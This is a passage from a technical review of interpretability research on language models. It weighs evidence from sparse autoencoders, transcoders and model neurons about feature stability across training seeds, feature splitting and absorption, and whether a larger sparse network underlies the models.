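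The two steering tests show that the dense model represents the kind of quotation mark in a direction that affects its output, but they provide no evidence about the connections. Researchers could probably find such a direction without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's average state after a single quote from its average state after a double one. For now, therefore, bridges provide less evidence than CLTs, which researchers have tested on much larger models and many more behaviours.

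A more direct test would be to change one feature in the dense model through a bridge and measure all the features at the next layer. If the dense model is simulating the sparse model, the features connected to the changed feature should respond as the sparse weights predict, and the others should change little beyond what interference would cause.

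## Whether different training runs find the same network

If one larger sparse network underlies a language model, separate training runs should find the same features, and there should be a definite number of them. Researchers can test this by training several dictionaries on the same model and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Most of these tests use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so they provide only indirect evidence about the features of a replacement model.

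Neither a match nor a mismatch between runs would be decisive. Training can settle on a poor solution, so two runs may produce different networks even if the larger network exists. Runs can also produce similar networks because they share training text, a loss function or a random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example of a shared seed. Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, so when another team matched features between neighbouring layers, part of the match probably came from the shared starting weights.

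### SAEs that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in the language model Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 units and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired every unit in one SAE with a different unit in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. A unit counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

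By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs of about 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The rule is not especially strict, since two directions with a similarity of 0.7 can be 45 degrees apart.

With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an SAE had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features must recur much more reliably than others.

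Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

Agreement also fell as the SAEs got wider, though it should have risen if they were partially recovering the same network. The drop may come partly from too little training, since longer training increased agreement. Wider SAEs also have more rare features, which get fewer training examples.

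### Which features recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature with a similar decoder vector. About half the features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

The reconstruction and the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. Removing unstable features had little effect on either, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. With more training, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so short training does not explain all the disagreement between runs.

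Other researchers are more optimistic about agreement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, obtained an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. For each SAE design, they had picked the settings that gave the highest agreement. The studies use different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable:

| Study | Model | Units in each SAE | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
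| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% of features shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% of features shared by two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% of features in at least 95% of the other runs |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | Average similarity of 0.80 |

Findings also differ on which SAE design is most consistent across runs. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with ReLU SAEs than with TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. At least some of the disagreement between runs therefore comes from the search method rather than from the language model.

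The share of features that recur across runs also depends on how many are active per token. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70m. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the features recurred in all three runs. The share fell to 56% with 128 active features and 3% with 256. Features with close neighbours in the dictionary recurred more often than others, although the researchers had expected them to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more ways to arrange the directions.

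### When the true features are known

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that guarantees a unique answer under some conditions. Every state must be an exact sum of at most *k* features, and no two different combinations of *k* features can give the same state. Given a suitable set of examples, every dictionary that meets these conditions and reproduces the examples exactly must contain the same directions, apart from their order and scale.

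These conditions can hold only if *k* is at most half the number of dimensions. Pythia-70m has 512 dimensions, so *k* can be at most 256, the value at which Lim and colleagues found almost no agreement. Real SAEs also don't reproduce states exactly. The set of examples in the theorem is huge. For 16 features with three active at a time, it has about 940,000 examples. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits.

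In practice, far fewer can be enough. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 states from 16 known features in eight dimensions, and TopK SAEs with 16 units recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97. In a larger test, they gave the SAE too few or too many units:

| True features | Units in the SAE | Similarity to the true features | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
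| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

With twice as many units as features, each run found nearly all the true features, but the runs matched less closely because the spare units allowed several ways to represent the same feature. Runs can therefore produce different results even when a definite network exists and each run has found it. In a language model, some features are far more common than others, so the same SAE may have spare units for common features and too few for rare ones.

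Runs may also agree on a region but not on the directions in it. Gerasimov and colleagues generated states from 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The units for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the runs roughly agreed on the plane. In GPT-2, too, unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region. But that region had an effective dimension about 60% as large as the whole residual stream, so this agreement is much less specific than agreement on a plane.

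Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, expect training runs to disagree about curved structures too. If a model represents temperature along a curve, two runs may divide it at different points, and both divisions can be equally good. They propose treating the whole curve as the unit of interpretation. That would explain why runs disagree, but it would also weaken the hypothesis of a larger sparse network, because a curve has no definite number of neurons.

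### Feature splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes can also differ in how specific their features are. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several specific features where a smaller one has a single general feature. Ameisen and colleagues give the missing "say 'during'" feature in Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) as an example.

Feature splitting is manageable if researchers can find all the pieces. They can group related features by hand, as in the Dallas case, but different features in a group may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism is general. A smaller CLT might have more general features, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

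In feature absorption, a general feature stays in the dictionary but stops responding to some cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to respond to words starting with "S" but was inactive on "short", even though the model can spell that word. A separate feature for "short" supplied the first-letter information instead. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature's direction, that feature no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

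They reproduced this with four known features in perpendicular directions and an SAE with four units. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made feature 1 active only when feature 0 was also active. After training, one unit responded to feature 0 only when feature 1 was absent, and another responded to feature 1 and output the directions of both features.

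The sparsity penalty favors absorption. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and feature 1 on 5%, so representing them separately would take an average of 0.30 active units per input. Absorption reduces the average to 0.25, and the reconstruction is still perfect. The SAE could have represented the correct features, but the loss would have been higher. Better optimization would therefore make absorption more likely, and separate runs could agree on the same wrong features. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate it.

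### Whether dictionary features are basic units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They moved features from larger SAEs for GPT-2 into smaller ones. Some features, such as one for "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE and generally improved its reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAE's list was incomplete. Others overlapped with features the smaller SAE already had and made its reconstruction worse unless they replaced those features.

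Some of these overlapping features resembled several features in the smaller SAE at once, so they looked like combinations rather than finer divisions. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six units can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A wider SAE can have nine units, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. The older penalty on total activation also favours the combined units. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the penalty for a blue square falls from 2 to about 1.41.

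Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real SAE by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people and Germany, among others. When they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

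Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a complete list of indivisible features. They have strong evidence that the lists are incomplete, but weaker evidence that the features can be divided. The second SAE left about 45% of the variance in the decoder vectors unexplained, and that remainder could include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A larger network could also have a separate neuron for Einstein whose output resembles that of related neurons.

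### Dictionaries for random networks

Readable features may not require a trained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model explained each sampled feature, then used the explanation to judge which tokens would activate that feature. In the larger models, the explanations often scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

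Scores were near chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. In the random networks, each token still started from the same vector each time, so an SAE could find features for particular words. Text also has sparse structure, because most words and topics are rare, and a random network may preserve or even strengthen that structure.

The scores did not measure one difference between the features. In trained models, features in later layers depended less on particular tokens, while features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models. But their result makes high interpretability scores, including the improving scores of larger CLTs, weak evidence for a larger sparse network.

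Agreement between seeds is a better test here. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although many features still had convincing explanations. So the stable features in the trained GPT-2 depend on something the model learned, not just on the text. They might still be combined or absorbed features. For transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that most features shared between seeds closely matched the model's own neurons.

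### One network or a family of networks

Ameisen and colleagues respond to feature splitting by pointing out that concepts exist at several levels of detail. A model could represent "animal", "dog" and "labrador", and a researcher might care about any of them. SAEs and CLTs produce a flat list of features, so Ameisen and colleagues suggest a hierarchical dictionary in which general and specific features can coexist.

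Gerasimov and colleagues trained an SAE to work at several levels of sparsity at once. In their design, 72% of features were stable, compared with 52% in an ordinary TopK SAE, while the variance explained fell from 89.2% to 87.6%. The result suggests that a more structured search can improve agreement between training runs, although levels of sparsity are not the same as levels of detail.

If concepts do exist at several levels, the model may be simulating a family of larger networks with different widths. A narrow one might have a single neuron for saying "during", while a wider one might have a neuron for each kind of context. This conflicts with the 2022 definition of a feature as something that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. If neurons keep splitting as the network grows, which features meet that definition depends on the network's size,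 and counting Haiku's features would require choosing a level of detail first.

A supporter of partial recovery could still describe the family of networks as one structure if wider networks always divided the neurons of narrower ones in the same way. Combined features complicate this, because "blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square". As with the "during" features, there is also a risk that almost any result would fit the hypothesis.

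Researchers could reduce that risk by checking which distinctions the model uses. If several "during" features write almost the same vector to the residual stream, later layers have little information to distinguish them, and a single neuron could replace the group from that point on. If the features write different vectors and later computation depends on the difference, the model is using the finer level. The right level could vary from one part of the model to another.

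## Whether the model's own neurons already do the job

A model's own neurons are fixed, unlike the features of a dictionary, which can change when it is retrained with a new seed. Together, the neurons reproduce every MLP output exactly. If a few neurons were enough on each token, and people could interpret them, researchers might not need a transcoder.

This looked unlikely in March 2025, when Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than both kinds of transcoder if only the activations above a cut-off were kept. But they also found that neurons were easier to interpret at higher activations. Above a certain cut-off, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on automated interpretability tests, although the remaining activity did not reproduce the model's predictions as well. Later studies have mostly kept the strong activations and changed how they select them and compensate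 for the ones they discard.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They measured the gap between the model's scores for the two verb forms, then fixed every unit outside a chosen circuit at its average activation and measured the gap again:

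faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Here *m* is the average gap, and "none" means that every unit is set to its average. If the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with every unit averaged and 4.8 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, averaging only the circuit's units. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the gap should fall to about 1.

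Earlier studies needed far more neurons than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for such circuits. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices of method, one of which was to treat the coordinates of the MLP output as neurons. These coordinates are the dimensions of the residual stream, and nothing in the architecture makes them more meaningful than other directions. The activations inside the layer are different, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Using these activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

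Arora and colleagues' other change was to choose units with RelP instead of Integrated Gradients, the usual method. Integrated Gradients moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on a contrasting prompt to its actual value and averages the gradient along the way. This took ten backward passes and can be noisy in deep models. RelP needs only one pass. It freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators, much as a local replacement model does. It also freezes part of each neuron's nonlinear function and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two numbers. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2, the ordinary calculation credits each number with the full 6, or 12 in total. Halving gives each number 3, so the credit adds up to the neuron's output.

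With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, out of some 459,000 at each token position. The circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features.

This result achieves less than a good replacement model would. The comparison is with SAEs, not transcoders, and the test sentences follow a few templates. Fixing the other neurons at their average values also preserves whatever they contribute equally to every sentence, so the 200 neurons explain the choice between singular and plural rather than the whole prediction. Still, the result shows that circuits made of neurons are not always too large to study, which removes one argument for dictionaries.

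Arora and colleagues also repeated the capital-city case in an instruction-trained version of the model. They found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and steering these groups changed the answer. The evidence for an intermediate step in the Dallas case therefore does not depend on the features of a larger sparse network.

### Two units in each neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the most detailed comparison of neurons with transcoders. It starts from the way neurons work in recent models such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama. These neurons are gated, so each one reads two directions and multiplies the results:

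g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

activation = σ(g) × u

The function σ is close to zero when *g* is negative and leaves large positive values almost unchanged. A strong activation therefore usually requires a positive *g*, but *u* can have either sign. When the activation is strong, the direction of input that changes it fastest is approximately

u · w_gate + g · w_up

If *g* and *u* are about equal in size, this points along w_up + w_gate when *u* is positive and along w_up − w_gate when *u* is negative. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the positive and negative activations of one neuron respond to quite different inputs. Someone who looks at both together could easily conclude that the neuron mixes unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the positive and negative activations as two units.

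On each token, the method keeps the strongest activations in every layer, typically 32 to 128, and sets the rest to zero. In Qwen 3, the activation needed to rank among the strongest is about ten times as high in late layers as in early ones, so a single cut-off for the whole model would keep too few neurons in early layers or too many in late ones. Keeping a fixed number per layer avoids this problem.

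### A replacement model made of neurons

Dropping the weaker activations still did a lot of damage. In Gemma 3 4B, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore added a linear correction to each layer:

ŷ = Wy + b

Here *y* is the output of the kept neurons, and *W* and *b* are learned in a short training run that reduces both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. This corrected version is the neuron replacement mentioned earlier. Across the models tested, it has a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a higher FVU.

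The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because their correction, *W*, was trained to match the model's predictions and the transcoders did not get a similar one. *W* also changes each neuron's output, so the units are no longer exactly the model's own. But in Gemma 3 4B, *W* has only about 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with about 1.3 billion in a transcoder with 262,144 features, and it can only redirect the output of neurons that are already active. The result is therefore good evidence that the strongest activations contain most of what the model needs for its predictions. Whether they beat transcoders will remain unclear until someone gives both the same correction.

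In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the model's own neurons, but TopK transcoders had lower scores than the neurons. Part of the Gemma Scope transcoders' advantage may come from features that merge several neurons, which shortens the paths through the graph.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

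Attribution graphs built from transcoders and from neurons often contained nearly the same units. To measure this overlap, Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with a single neuron's reading and writing directions, respectively. Chance matches are very unlikely. In Gemma 3 4B, a random vector would have a similarity of only about 0.08 with the closest of a layer's 20,480 sign-split reading directions.

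In 13 open-source transcoders, neuron features were usually a small part of the dictionary but were active far more often than other features. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of all feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model, and 37.1% and 82.8% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Their share of activations was often much lower in early layers.

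Neuron features are also somewhat more selective than the neurons they resemble. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

The transcoder's faithfulness to the original MLP layer came mostly from the features that resemble neurons. In the same layer, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the original layer's. The neuron features alone gave almost the same figure, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. An equal number of the model's strongest neurons matched the original at least as well as the full transcoder did.

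This comparison favors neuron features, because an MLP layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons. But a real feature spread over several neurons should also be very similar to the Jacobian. In the earlier example of ten neurons that share one feature, the matrix for that feature alone would have a similarity of 11/√130, or 0.96, with the neurons' combined Jacobian. If the other transcoder features were mostly of this kind, one would expect a similarity far above 0.05. But the Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions.

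### Which features survive a new seed

They also trained pairs of transcoders with different random seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors.

| Type of transcoder | Features in the dictionary | Stable features | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 |
| TopK | 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 |
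| TopK | 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 |
| TopK, other training code | 262,000 | 28,000 | 14,000 |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 |

In the main TopK series, making the dictionary about 30 times as large only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features. The largest dictionary has 22,000 stable features, close to the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons, but this is partly a coincidence, since only 10,500 of the 22,000 are neuron features.

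Many other features in the TopK transcoders seem to be partly left over from random initialization. Their encoder vectors still had a median similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, compared with about zero for neuron features. When training started from neuron directions instead, the share of features whose encoder vectors had a similarity above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with little change in the reconstruction error. So the training loss leaves many directions undetermined, as one would expect on the imitation view.

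The JumpReLU result supports partial recovery much more strongly. That transcoder had about 54,000 stable features that did not match any single neuron, and most of its active features had moved well away from their starting directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski report the unmatched features but have not studied them. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also use JumpReLU.

If all 54,000 were genuine, the larger sparse network would need roughly 75,000 units for this layer, between three and four times the layer's number of sign-split neurons. But as the absorption experiments showed, stability may not be enough to establish that they are genuine. Gemma Scope's transcoders also use JumpReLU, and their non-neuron features matched the Jacobian poorly.

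### Where neurons fall short

Neurons look much less interpretable when researchers consider more than their strongest activations. In one test, a language model saw ten text excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further excerpt belonged to. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range.

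Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether neurons and transcoders detect common word pairs, such as "social security". For each of 1,500 pairs, they picked the unit in the first six layers that best distinguished the pair from text with only one of the two words in place. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the pair. The text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for Gemma 3 4B's transcoder and in almost none for the model's neurons.

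The neurons still contain information about the pairs. A classifier that used only the best single neuron had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) With eight neurons, the AUC rose to between 0.98 and 0.99, as expected if the feature is spread over several neurons.

This does not prove that the model itself uses word pairs as units, since sparse dictionaries can find such patterns even in random networks. The advantage of transcoders also depends on how they are trained. For Qwen 3 4B, a plain TopK transcoder found the right pair in only 2.6% of cases, while a version trained at several widths at once found it in 21.7%. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has far more neurons per layer, individual neurons matched 20.1% of the pairs. On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, on topics such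 as sentiment, facts and code, neurons did at least as well as transcoders.

In a later layer, layer 22 of 34, several mixed neurons are active when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and a third to "ted", "teddy" and "red". One of the researchers' transcoders had features whose strongest activations were all on "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors approximated the decoder vector of one such feature with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest neuron alone. Superposition predicts this result, but it is a single case.

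The results for addition are more mixed. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and removing them lowered accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for the same layer, 87 features wrote to the same part of the output. Removing the 63 that closely resembled neurons lowered accuracy to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artifacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 apparently supplied part of the same signal, which is a reason not to dismiss them entirely.

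### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata bases the claim that networks are already clean partly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. With each neuron's signs counted separately, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

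Much of that difference comes from better tools and different models, but some of it depends on definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, such as responding to one kind of text or playing one causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what one counts as a single thing and how weak an activation one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether to count that as one job or three is partly a matter of taste.

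Cammarata's results from image models depend less on such judgements. The original evidence for superposition included a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Superposition would require a later neuron to read this combination back out, but according to Cammarata, none does. Cammarata also retrained the model with architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the retrained model's last layer were. If the original had mixed concepts because it was too small to keep them separate, the retrained model should have mixed them too.

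Models of different sizes provide another test. With fewer neurons, superposition should put more unrelated features into each one. Cammarata trained versions of the image model over a 300-fold range of sizes and instead found neurons for broader concepts in the smaller ones, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is good evidence about those image models, but language has far more rare facts and phrases, and the toy model stored rare features in superposition most readily.

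The idea that neurons grow by adding related jobs is also easy to fit to a neuron's jobs after the fact, because people can find a connection between almost any two things. A stricter test would give raters some groups of jobs from one neuron and others assembled from several neurons, without telling them which is which. If the growth is as orderly as Cammarata suggests, raters should be able to pick out the groups that came from one neuron.

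### Predicting neurons from descriptions

Tigges and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's behaviour a short description can predict. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP layers called experts. They divided each neuron's activity into "modes" by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use it. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

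AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers removed a neuron and put these estimates in its place, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair.

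The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison, because a random passage rarely relates to Colorado. The 73% figure is stronger evidence because it concerns the neuron's effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations.

Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each token raised the language model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objected that this result came from a single model and left out its shared expert, an MLP layer that processes every token. With the shared expert counted, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

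inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary, non-expert models, the share fell with size but the number rose:

| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
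| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers. Nobody could read a graph with that many units per token, even if each one had a clear description. These tests set the other neurons to zero, so a trained correction like Shabalin and Piotrowski's might greatly reduce the number needed. Many of the neurons may also matter only slightly for any given answer, as the small circuits for subject-verb agreement suggest.

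Another objection concerns the text used in the tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations are most useful in unfamiliar situations and asks for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Neurons have one advantage over a CLT on such inputs, because a graph that includes all of them doesn't need error nodes, but their descriptions may still fail. The scrambled request that Haiku's CLT failed on would be a good test of whether neuron descriptions do better.

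### What neurons write

Most studies label a neuron by the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. They read its output vector with the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens uses Jacobians averaged over many token positions.

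One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the output "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist). An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron did not mention "John".

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is relevant to superposition because a neuron always writes along the same line. If it served two unrelated features, it would tend to add something for both whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. The low rate suggests that such sharing is rare among concepts strong enough for the lens to detect, though a neuron could still contribute faintly to many other features.

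Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. That may be good enough for someone who treats interpretability tools as instruments, since using neurons requires no further training.

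### Where superposition could remain

Readable neurons leave much less polysemanticity for superposition to explain. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, and superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network.

Within MLP layers, the evidence now favours a limited version of the larger sparse network. In later layers, neurons account for much of what transcoders learn reliably and most of what matches the layer's Jacobian. Features shared among neurons are more likely to be found in early layers and among rare features such as word pairs, although the "red" example comes from a later layer. A larger sparse network might therefore have many more units than the model in early layers and relatively few more in late layers.

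In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that having it everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably not be worth it, and that compression is much more necessary in the stream than in the neurons. Gemma 3 4B, for example, has about 348,000 neurons in total, all writing to a stream with 2,560 dimensions. Linsefors also cites a method that divides a model's weights into components and found fewer active components in MLP layers than there were neurons.

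If Linsefors is right, switching from transcoder features to neurons does not get rid of the dense connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that even perfect features would have to pass information through the narrow stream, and the same applies to perfectly readable neurons.

Features could also be spread over neurons in several layers. CLTs are designed to find such features, but there is only weak evidence that they do. In two small open-source CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer where it read. The correlation ranged from −0.59 to −0.93, depending on the model and layer. They suggest that the connections to later layers are unfaithful to the original model, which would fit the shortcuts that CLTs learned in the XOR experiment.

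A feature that resembles no single neuron might still be a real feature spread over several layers. If one neuron in layer 10 and another in layer 15 each supply part of a fact, a unit that stands for both may not resemble either. Comparing features with single neurons therefore cannot distinguish a real feature from a shortcut. Showing that both neurons are readable cannot do so either, because the underlying model would still have no single neuron for the fact they jointly represent.
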